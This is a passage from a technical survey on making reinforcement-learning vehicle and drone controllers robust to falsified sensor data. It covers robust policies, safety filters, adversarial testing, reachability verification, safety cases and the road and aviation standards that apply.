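Suppose a robot's sensor shows a clear path past a pedestrian, and the estimated value is 0.9 for going straight and 0.7 for turning aside. If the pedestrian could be half a metre closer to the path than the sensor shows, these values might fall to −0.2 and 0.6. The ordinary policy goes straight, but CARRL turns because it compares the lower values. Comparing these values is more selective than treating the pedestrian as half a metre wider, because they also reflect how the pedestrian is likely to move.

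CARRL calculates a lower bound on the value because finding the exact minimum would take too long. It does this by bounding the network's nonlinear units, as one version of the smoothness penalty does. In the collision-avoidance test, the calculation took about 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary policy.

In that test, a simulated robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of direction. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. Everett and colleagues trained the policy on unfalsified data, added CARRL without retraining the policy, and then falsified the other agent's position. The attacker knew the network and chose errors that favoured the worst action.

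Collisions fell as CARRL's assumed error increased. The reward rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1 metres, but fell sharply above about 0.2 metres because the robot became too cautious to reach its goal. In one run with unfalsified data and an assumed error of 2 metres, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues explain that extreme caution can take the robot into situations unlike those in its training, where its value estimates are unreliable.

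CARRL did very well when the assumed error was only slightly larger than the real one. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, false measurements cut the score from a perfect 200 to 105, and CARRL brought it back to 200. Much larger assumed errors lowered the score, as in the collision test.

CARRL covers both constant and changing errors, provided they stay within ε. Choosing ε is the difficult part. For ordinary sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting it to twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95% of readings. But an attacker can choose a larger error every time.

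CARRL guarantees only a limit on how much estimated value the robot can lose by not knowing the true state. It cannot guarantee that the estimates are right or that the robot won't crash. The version tested requires a short list of actions, so it would need changes for a car with continuously variable acceleration.

### Filtering a drone's observations

Two filters can start from the same worst case and have very different results. Zongo and Wei tested two such filters on their simulated delivery drones, whose policy had learned from accurate data when to slow down, hold speed or speed up. Both filters calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false satellite data. At the best setting, this calculation assumes that each pair of drones is up to 84 metres closer together along each axis, and approaching faster, than it appears to be.

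The action filter then applies a barrier function to that situation. For two drones that must stay 100 metres apart, the margin is

*h* = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

With an α of 5 seconds, two drones 200 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a margin of 40,000 − 10,000 − 10,000 = 20,000. The filter checks each of the three actions and allows those that keep at least 80% of the margin after one second. If the policy chose a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the closest allowed one.

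The observation filter gives the policy the worst-case situation in place of the measured one and doesn't change the action the policy then chooses. The table shows near-collisions per simulated episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Size of the error, as a share of the maximum | Policy alone | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
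| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested, including those not shown | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The observation filter also raised the average minimum distance between drones from 250 to 375 metres. The action filter made almost no difference to near-collisions, even though it nearly always had a permitted action available. At the most cautious setting, it overrode almost every decision when the real errors were small, but this didn't improve safety.

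Zongo and Wei argue that the action filter checks only one second ahead and interrupts manoeuvres that the policy has learned to spread over many seconds. Each action also changes a drone's speed by only about 2.6 metres per second, so one action has little effect on a 100-metre separation. A barrier function designed or trained together with the policy might work better.

The action filter has a formal guarantee, which could matter to regulators, while the observation filter's safety depends on how the policy responds. But in these simulations, near-collisions were about as frequent with the action filter as without it. The filter's one-second prediction assumes that the neighbouring drone holds its speed, although that drone's own controller may change it.

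Both filters depend on a correct limit for the error. When the observation filter was set for errors of up to 10% of the maximum, near-collisions remained frequent once the real errors reached 25%. The filters also treat each drone's reported heading as correct, so an attacker who could falsify headings might make two drones on a head-on course appear to be crossing safely.

Like CARRL, the observation filter prepares for the worst case, but it uses a single worst situation for all actions, while CARRL finds a separate worst case for each action. The difference can matter when slowing down avoids the drone ahead but brings another closer from behind. Zongo and Wei did not compare the two methods.

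### When the command itself is altered

An attacker who can change the controller's memory may alter a command after the policy has chosen it. A filter that checks the command before it is altered would approve the original and not detect the change.

ASGARD, which Salehi and Pattabiraman developed for drones, puts a small neural network between the policy and the motors. The network compares the policy's command with an internal estimate of the drone's situation and the policy's expected movement, then sends the motors a corrected command. When the team corrupted one of four commands in simulation, ASGARD completed 95% of missions without a crash, while a plain RL controller completed about 40%. With all four corrupted, ASGARD completed 67% and the plain controller completed none.

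This protection assumes that the attacker cannot alter ASGARD itself or the commands it sends to the motors. ASGARD estimates the drone's situation from the drone's recent measured movements, so false sensor data could also make this estimate wrong. Salehi and Pattabiraman did not test sensor attacks.

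## Testing and formal verification before deployment

Engineers can also look for dangerous behaviour before a vehicle enters service. Testing the controller in selected situations can reveal failures. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every situation within stated limits, so it can also prove that the controller will not fail within those limits.

### Testing with a trained opponent

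Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so driving there is a slow way to find failures. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill, 2024) cites an estimate that an automated vehicle would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. A faster method is to use RL to train another simulated road user to cause crashes. This road user doesn't need access to the controller's software, because it learns from how the vehicle reacts.

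Behzadan and Munir proposed comparing collision-avoidance systems by training a hostile car to hit the cars that use them. The hostile car earned 200 points for a collision and lost points at each step in proportion to its distance from the target. They trained it separately against a car using conventional model predictive control (MPC) and a car controlled by a policy trained with RL. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 22.44 seconds to hit the MPC car and 51.31 seconds to hit the RL car. Training the hostile car took about 890 simulated drives against the RL car, compared with 470 against the MPC car.

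The hostile car eventually hit both drivers, though the learned driver avoided it for longer. The test compared only one driver of each kind in one racing simulator. The sensors were accurate, so the result does not support Huang and Zhu's claim about false data.

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) object that Behzadan and Munir's hostile car was not required to drive like a person. In the examples, it came up from behind at high speed, so the crash was very hard to avoid and would have been the hostile car's fault. Such a crash doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness in the controller.

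### A lead car with limits

Kuutti and colleagues placed an opponent vehicle ahead of the car under test on a straight motorway. The opponent controlled only its own acceleration, between −6 and 2 metres per second squared, and had to keep its speed within a set range. Its reward was 1 divided by the follower's headway in seconds, capped at 100, so a headway of two seconds gave a reward of 0.5 and a headway of half a second gave 2.

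The tests used two neural-network followers, both designed to keep a headway of two seconds. One had learned by imitation, copying an example driver's actions, and the other by RL. Each drove 50,000 simulated episodes of up to five minutes, on roads with varying grip. The table shows the average number of collisions per 2,500 episodes.

| Lead car's permitted speed | Follower trained by imitation | Follower trained by RL |
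|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s (the range used in training) | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In all, the opponents caused 11,243 collisions in 100,000 episodes, 11,227 with the imitation-trained follower and 16 with the RL-trained one. All 16 occurred in tests where the lead car could go faster than it could during the follower's training, another sign that learned controllers perform worse outside the range of conditions they were trained on.

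In ordinary tests, each follower had driven for 10 simulated hours behind a car that followed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency ones, and neither had crashed. The imitation-trained follower had looked safer, because its smallest gap was 23.8 metres and the other's was 7.8 metres. The opponent exposed a flaw that had not shown up in the scripted tests. The imitation-trained follower kept accelerating to close the gap when its headway was above two seconds, even if the car ahead was already slowing down.

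The results don't show that RL is generally safer than imitation, because the RL-trained follower also had a memory and received its own acceleration as an input, and either could have helped. The study didn't include a conventional controller, and its two-second headway is much longer than a platoon would use. Kuutti and colleagues kept the sensor readings accurate so that every collision would point to a weakness in the policy.

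### Why few failures prove little

The 16 collisions may understate how often the RL-trained follower can fail. In each training run, the opponent tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, and it settled on different ways in different runs. More runs or a better training method might have revealed others.

In a follow-up study, *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained the imitation-based follower further against 25 opponents that kept learning as it improved. New opponents trained against the finished follower caused an average of 78 collisions per 2,500 episodes, compared with 800 before the extra training. The new opponents still found weaknesses that training against the first 25 had not removed.

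Another follower trained against a single fixed opponent. It crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 episodes against new opponents and 55 times in ordinary driving. A third version never crashed, but its average headway was 21 seconds, a gap of nearly 600 metres, which made it useless even though a test that counts only collisions would rank it first.

Some testers also measure how long the opponent trains before it first causes a crash, assuming that a safer car takes longer to defeat. Zhu and colleagues point out that this time depends partly on the training algorithm, and that two cars may first crash in situations of different difficulty. They instead reward the opponent for driving aggressively without causing a collision, since a safer car should tolerate more aggression. In a simple check with two conventional followers, opponents braked harder in front of the one designed to keep the longer gap,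 as expected.

Random tests at least allow a statistical limit. If collisions happen independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of having none in *T* hours is

*e*^(−*rT*)

With *T* at 10 hours and *r* at 0.3 collisions per hour, the probability of no collision is about 5%. Ten hours without a collision therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 per hour, or one collision every three hours and 20 minutes. This limit applies only to traffic like that in the test, and not to attacks, because an attacker can create the same rare situation every time.

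### Adaptive stress testing

A trained opponent may find crashes that would almost never happen in practice. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method that looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. The tester assigns a probability to each thing that can vary in the simulation, such as another aircraft's movement. RL then searches for a sequence that ends in failure and has the highest

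log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃ + …

where each *p* is the probability of what happened at that step. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions with a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. An extension searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not. It could help show whether learning caused a crash by comparing a learned follower with a conventional one under the same false data.

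Adaptive stress testing can vary sensor noise as well as traffic. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The tester controls how the pedestrians accelerate and adds errors to the car's measurements of their positions and velocities. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep RL found failures more efficiently than Monte Carlo tree search, and that the failures it found were more likely to occur.

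Kuutti and colleagues object that the pedestrian would be to blame for most of the collisions found this way, and that the tested car used only a simple rule-based controller. The objection about blame matters less for security, because a car that hits someone after receiving false data is dangerous whoever is at fault.

Sensor noise is still a poor model of an attack, because the search favours likely errors. Suppose a gap sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Ten consecutive readings that are each 2 metres too long are about 500 million times less likely than ten perfect readings, so they score 20 lower. The search would favour almost any other route to a crash, but an attacker who controls the sensor can produce such readings at will.

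To include falsified data, a tester could drop the probability score for the attacked sensor, allow any reading that the vehicle's own checks would accept, and search for the worst crash within those limits. Panda's search for damaging false positions in simulated drone flights was similar, and the RL attack generators for vehicle strings could serve the same purpose in platoons. The tester should also record what each simulated attacker knew and could change, because a crash that requires full access to the vehicle's computer needs a different remedy from one that requires only a radio.

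### Calculating every state a vehicle can reach

Reachability analysis replaces individual test drives with a calculation that follows a range of starting states at once. At each step, it computes every reading the sensor could give, every command the controller could issue in response, and every state the vehicle could then be in. If none of these states is a collision and the assumptions hold, the vehicle is safe for the period covered.

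As an example, take a follower and a leader at the same steady speed, 16 to 18 metres apart, with a gap sensor that can be wrong by up to 1 metre. The sensor can read anything from 15 to 19 metres. Suppose the controller is a tiny network with one unit:

acceleration = 0.5 × max(0, reading − 17) − 0.5

For readings from 15 to 19, the max term lies between 0 and 2, so the acceleration lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second squared. If the follower holds its command for one second, the gap changes by at most 0.25 metres and ends between 15.75 and 18.25. The next step starts from this wider range and includes the new differences in speed.

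The calculation is slightly too pessimistic. When the true gap is 16 metres, the sensor reads at most 17, so the network always brakes and the gap grows to 16.25. The figure of 15.75 combines the shortest gap with an acceleration that can only occur at longer gaps. Such overestimates never cause the tool to miss a collision, but they build up with each step. Eventually the calculated range may include a collision that could not happen, and the tool must return "unknown".

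Real networks have hundreds of units or more, and specialised tools calculate the range of their outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 contest that ranked 13 of these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits layer by layer and splits a problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so guessing was likely to lower a tool's score.

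A proof can also differ slightly from what the computer does, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. A result very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe can therefore change with the software that runs the network, so Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules on this in 2026. Engineers can allow for the difference by requiring a small extra margin.

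These contests examine a network on its own. To check a vehicle, the analysis also has to include how the vehicle moves and what its sensors report. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the sensor error as an opponent that can pick any value within a limit at every moment. For each starting state they calculate

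*V* = the smallest safety margin that the worst errors could produce before the time limit

A collision is possible if *V* is zero or less. For a neural network, the method calculates the range of commands the network could give in each state, then uses the most dangerous one. The method was applied to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and to a rover with a neural-network controller.

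CARRL limits the harm from a false reading one decision at a time, while reachability analysis follows the effects of many decisions in a row. The analysis covers constant, random and gradually growing errors, provided they stay within the limit. In the earlier braking example, the follower kept a gap of 17 metres and needed 12.5 to stop safely, so it could still stop safely with a constant error of up to 4.5 metres. If the error grew just before the leader braked, the follower would also be closing in when the braking began, so reachability analysis might show that a smaller error is already dangerous.

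### A platoon with false readings and late messages

*Impacts of Constrained Sensing and Communication based Attacks on Vehicular Platoons* (Sun, Al-Hashimi and colleagues, 2019) used reachability analysis to determine what an attacker could do to conventional platoon controllers. In the first part of the study, the cars had front and rear sensors and exchanged no messages. The attacker knew the controller's design and could falsify the gap or speed readings of one or two cars. The false readings had to stay within the sensor's range and precision, and could not make a car accelerate or brake beyond its limits.

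For each possible collision, the team calculated whether any permitted series of false readings would lead to it. Such readings could cause many of the collisions, mostly at relative speeds of about 2 to 8 metres per second (7 to 29 km/h). Falsifying one car's readings could make two other cars collide, because each car reacts to its neighbours. For some combinations of attacked car and intended victim, the team found no way to cause a crash.

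The second part examined a CACC platoon whose messages arrived late but unaltered, so digital signatures would not reveal the attack. A late message reports an old acceleration. If acceleration can change by at most *j* metres per second squared each second, and a message is at most τ seconds late, then

error in the reported acceleration ≤ *j* × τ

With *j* = 2 and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the error is at most 0.5 metres per second squared. The team assumed that the attacker chooses this error and that the car in front behaves in the worst possible way. They then calculated the shortest headway at which two cars travelling steadily at 30 metres per second could not crash within 20 seconds.

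In one case, the calculated minimum safe headway was about 0.64 seconds. In a direct simulation of the same case, the cars collided at 0.6 seconds, so the calculated limit was at most slightly too cautious. Slow engine and brake response increased the required headway more than late messages did. A designer could use such results to set a platoon's minimum gap, which is more useful than learning only that some attack succeeded.

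The paper also reports that in every case examined, the worst possible crash was at a relative speed of at least 6.5 metres per second. This figure is less informative because the permitted starting states included cars that were almost touching and already closing at 5 metres per second, which would have crashed even without an attack.

### What verification tools could prove in 2026

The annual ARCH competition tests tools on complete systems, in which a neural network controls a simulated vehicle or machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 problems.

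The cruise control problem is the closest to a platoon. The leader begins to slow at about 2 metres per second squared, and the tool must prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this, each in less than four seconds of computing time. But the cars start at least 79 metres apart, well above the 52 metres required at 30 metres per second. The network also receives exact measurements, and its design is based on model predictive control rather than RL.

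The table shows the results for this problem and four others.

| Problem | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Four-rotor drone reaching and holding a set height | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Same robot, RL with adversarial training | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
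| Spacecraft docking, RL | 40 s | No tool proved it |

Adversarial training on whole ranges of possible states, instead of single states, made the robot's controller much easier to verify. The verification tool CORA took 2.3 seconds on the adversarially trained controller and 412 seconds on the ordinary one. Designers who want a proof may therefore need to plan for it when they train the policy.

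In the docking problem, simulations looked safe, but the range of states CORA calculated grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance from the other spacecraft. A controller may still be safe when a proof fails, but engineers then have only test results to judge it by.

### Size, time and the vehicle model

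The networks in the ARCH problems have at most five hidden layers, about a thousand units and 12 inputs. The car-following policy that Lichtlé and colleagues trained has four layers of 64 units, which is within that size. A drone policy that takes in a depth image of more than 20,000 pixels has far more inputs. Verification tools can handle larger networks in isolation, but analyzing a network's behavior over repeated decisions is much harder.

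The number of quantities needed to describe the vehicles can limit the analysis even more. Lin and colleagues' method, which Sun and colleagues also applied to late messages, normally calculates its answer on a grid. With 50 points for each quantity, two cars described by five quantities need about 310 million grid points, and a sixth quantity would raise this to nearly 16 billion. Sun and colleagues therefore analysed only one pair of cars. A drone described by 12 quantities cannot be analysed this way without simplification.

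Faster methods can handle longer platoons if the model is simple. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) proves that all six members of a simplified platoon avoid an obstacle. The basic calculation produced bounds that were too loose to prove this, but a refined version succeeded. The proof covers three seconds and very small disturbances.

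Proofs that cover only a short period have a serious weakness against gradual attacks. When Sun and colleagues allowed one false sensor, the collisions came 90 to 120 seconds after the attack began. A proof covering the first five seconds from normal driving would have missed all of them. One way to cover a longer time is to prove that the vehicles always return to the original range of starting states, so that the same proof applies again. This is difficult when false readings can keep pushing the vehicles away from that range.

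Every proof also depends on the vehicle model. For the false-sensor analysis, Sun and colleagues assumed that cars carry out acceleration commands immediately, although their results for late messages show how much a slow response matters. In the ARCH competition, a small change in the model reversed one result. Three tools proved that a controller updating its command 20 times a second keeps a pendulum within its limits. The fourth, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous and found that the pendulum broke the limits.

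## Safety cases, standards and regulation

Before a learned controller goes into service, someone has to decide whether its tests, proofs and safeguards are enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that others can check it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones until test results, calculations or records can support each of them directly. A reviewer can then look for claims without evidence, or for ways the main claim could be false even if all the smaller ones were true.

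### A safety case for a learned follower

Suppose a learned policy now drives the follower from the earlier braking example. The safety case's main claim is that the follower will not hit the vehicle ahead, even if an attacker falsifies its measured gap. The stated operating conditions are a dry motorway, a steady speed of 25 metres per second and a desired gap of 17 metres, with no other vehicle cutting in. The follower needs 12.5 metres of that gap to cover its half-second braking delay, which leaves 4.5 metres for errors.

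| Smaller claim | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|
| The policy matches the leader's speed and keeps the measured gap within 1 metre of 17 metres | Simulated and track driving, tests with trained opponents, proofs covering a few seconds |
| The follower starts braking within half a second and brakes as hard as the leader | Brake tests and maintenance records |
| The measured gap exceeds the true gap by less than 3.5 metres | Sensor trials, which record ordinary errors |
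| The follower drops back when the operating conditions no longer hold | Tests of how it detects rain, ice and vehicles cutting in |

The allowances in the first and third claims can add up to no more than 4.5 metres. If the policy let the measured gap vary by 2 metres instead of 1, the sensor could be wrong by only 2.5 metres.

The third claim is the weakest step. A million radar readings without a large error are good evidence of how the radar behaves in traffic, but not of how it behaves under attack, when the attacker chooses the error. The residual test doesn't solve this problem, because errors that pass it can add up. A second sensor of a different kind would help, but the developer would then have to argue that nobody can falsify both sensors at once. Instead of a record of past errors, that argument would need an analysis of what an attacker would require.

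The evidence for the first claim is also incomplete, since no published experiment appears to have falsified the measurements of a learned platoon controller while it was driving. More ordinary driving would not supply the missing evidence, because it doesn't include attacks.

A developer could narrow the claim, for instance by promising safety against false radio messages only if the on-board sensors are correct. Lyons and colleagues proved roughly this for their conventional controller. The narrower claim leaves out the real danger of incorrect on-board sensor data, but the assumption is explicit, so a regulator can decide whether to accept it.

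### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. It has six stages, each ending with a piece of argument that follows a reusable pattern. If the evidence at one stage is not good enough, the developers go back to an earlier one.

The original AMLAS method suits supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

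| Stage | What developers do in AMLAS | What differs for RL |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component | Nothing |
| Requirements | Translate these into terms that engineers can train and test against | Requirements concern whole sequences of actions, because one action is seldom safe or unsafe by itself |
| Data | Specify and justify the datasets | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the datasets |
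| Learning | Train candidate models, choose one and record the decisions | The record includes the reward function |
| Verification | Check the chosen model independently | The checks look for dangerous behaviour that a high reward could hide |
| Deployment | Test the model inside the whole system and log its errors | The log covers the events leading up to each error |

The data stage changes most because an RL policy generates its own training data by acting, usually in a simulator. Developers therefore have to show that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's real motion, covers the situations the vehicle will meet and supplies inputs like those of the real sensors. If the safety case has to cover attacks, a simulator that always gives the platoon follower the true gap would not cover all the necessary situations.

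A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, which could be very useful against falsified sensor data. Dash and colleagues found that a policy trained against one falsified sensor could fail completely when the attack moved to another. A verification team could check for this by withholding some kinds of attack from the developers and testing the policy on them.

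However, AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. If the hazard analysis did not list falsified gap data, a team could complete all six stages without considering an attacker.

### A worked example that fails

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in zones that could damage the goods. The developers trained a policy and tested it from random starting positions. The verification team repeated the tests with new trials, then ran 250 trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

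| | Requirement | Developers' random trials | Verifiers' random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the random trials. The verifiers then used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, and the policy also met its requirements on that model, with 60.4% of missions reaching the goal. Only the targeted trials, which started the vehicle near the obstacle, showed the policy missing two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage to revise the three plans.

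The evidence for some of the passes is weak. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on the 60.2% is about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. For the same reason, the 57.6% near the obstacle could fall short by chance. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the table compares it with an average of 15.5 steps, and many missions could still be above 20.

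The paper also swaps two labels in the formulas for the probability model, so as written they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. This is evidently a slip, since the reported results make sense, but an independent reviewer of a safety case should catch this kind of error.

The example is a demonstration with requirements far too lax for road use, and its sensors were accurate throughout. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat it with a physical robot. They also describe an earlier safety case for an RL component on a small Quanser car. Its developers applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and did so when the component already existed.

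### Which road standards cover an attacker

Several standards describe what a car maker's safety or security argument should contain. The first four in the table are voluntary, though authorities and customers may expect companies to follow them. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it.

| Document | Edition | What it requires | Deliberate falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Finding and reducing hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or the sensors fall short | Outside its scope |
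| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | A safety argument for AI components, with evidence on data, training, testing and monitoring | Not its subject |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A full safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | Requires a security plan but leaves the details to other standards |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Analysing threats and managing security risks over the vehicle's whole life | Covered |
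| UN Regulation 155 | In force since 2021 | A certified security management system at the manufacturer, and security approval for each type of vehicle | Covered |

ISO 26262, an older standard, covers hardware failures and mistakes in design or software. ISO 21448 adds cases where every part works as designed. If a steel bridge reflects the radar beam and the car overestimates the gap by 10 metres, ISO 21448 requires the developer to identify and address that situation. If someone with a transmitter causes the same error, the car crashes in the same way, but ISO 21448 does not apply because the cause is a security matter.

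ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, covers attacks that use a transmitter to falsify sensor data. Engineers list what an attacker could do, then rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge required. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard doesn't specify how large an error in the measured gap between vehicles a controller must tolerate.

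UN Regulation 155 comes closest to naming the attacks on platoons. Its annex of threats lists spoofed radio messages between vehicles during platooning and spoofed satellite signals. The corresponding countermeasure is to check that messages are authentic and unaltered. This check stops an outsider, but not an attacker who controls a vehicle in the platoon, as in the simulations by Kalogiannis and colleagues.

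### New rules for automated driving

Regulators are also starting to require safety cases by law. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own.

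UN Regulation 185, the text for countries that approve vehicles, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The rules cover lorries and buses as well as cars. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), and they set no single performance threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). They apply only to systems that do the whole job of driving, so a platoon follower whose driver must keep watching the road would fall outside them.

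This approach allows new kinds of controller, but it depends on authorities being able to judge the argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. But the car makers' representative maintained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing vehicle rules still worked for machine learning as companies then used it. Neither view establishes whether an authority could find the weak step in the follower's safety case. The UN group responsible for the new rules expects to finish drafting amendments by January 2029, according to a request listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

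The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a trained network, because no single number inside it corresponds to a requirement. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" to deal with this. Developers would have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on new data and in all foreseeable conditions.

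The paper is guidance, not law, and it restricts what EASA will initially accept. A model trained on labelled examples is not allowed to perform functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The limit is stricter for models trained on unlabelled data. The paper defers RL to a later edition.

That edition is still a proposal. EASA (2026) released it in June, with guidance on RL and on aircraft that operate without a human present, and accepted comments until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed it as proposed.

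The industry standard is late as well. SAE ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish in Europe as ED-324, describes how to develop and assure aviation systems that use machine learning. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on information security has the same target date, and another on RL and the standard's gaps in covering it is due in June 2027. A company that wants to certify an RL flight controller will therefore have to wait for RL-specific advice even after the main standard is published.

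ASTM F3269, last revised in 2021 or later, offers another way to support a safety case, through run-time assurance. It covers designs such as the simplex arrangement, in which a monitor switches control from a complex function to a simpler, trusted backup when it detects unsafe behavior. The complex function may be learned, so the standard could suit RL well, but it doesn't solve the problem of a monitor that relies on the same spoofed position as the policy.

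Many drones never go through certification. In the EU, small drones on low-risk flights need no prior authorisation, and for riskier flights the operator usually submits a risk assessment of the planned operation. The operator may then have to assess whether a spoofed signal could mislead the controller, and may know very little about how the manufacturer trained it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, affects vehicles and aircraft mainly by amending the EU's vehicle-approval and aviation laws. Most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the amended laws. These requirements include protection against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model fail.

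In aviation, the change comes through Article 108 of the Act. EASA responded by publishing proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and will extend to RL later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA expects the work to affect drone manufacturers, among others.

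### Faults that happen and faults that someone chooses

Safety and security engineers measure risk differently. Suppose a car has two gap sensors, and each overstates the gap by more than 3.5 metres in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both sensors do so in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which a safety engineer could reasonably call negligible. An attacker who can deceive both sensors can cause both errors at once whenever they like, so the calculation does not apply to attacks.

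EASA advises developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two versions are uncorrelated. This is good advice, but developers would normally check this on recorded data that doesn't include attacks. An attack can cause errors in both versions at once, and the check would miss this.

The same concept paper covers deliberate attacks more fully than most safety guidance. It says developers should identify security threats that affect safety, document their countermeasures and verify that these work. The threats it lists include "evasion" attacks, where small changes to the input cause large changes in the output, as well as poisoned training data and attempts to learn about a model by probing it. It also warns that no known protection works in every case and that protection may weaken faster than in ordinary aviation technology, so systems should be able to fail safely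 under a new kind of attack.

A team testing the network for robustness could miss a gap reading that is 10 metres too long. Such a reading doesn't fit the description of an evasion attack, because the change is large and the controller responds to it correctly. A team applying ISO 21448 could also miss it, because attacks are out of scope, as could a security team that protected the radio messages but assumed another team was responsible for the radar. The follower could therefore remain exposed even if each team did its own work properly.

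One remedy is to assume in the safety case that the attack has already succeeded. The developer then argues that the vehicle won't crash even if any one source of data is false, and doesn't have to guess how often someone will attempt an attack. The argument still needs a limit on what the attacker can do. The security analysis has to supply that limit, which may no longer hold when better equipment becomes available. UN Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to monitor for new threats. When monitoring shows that a limit no longer holds, the manufacturer should reopen the safety case, but the safety and security standards don't by themselves ensure that this happens.

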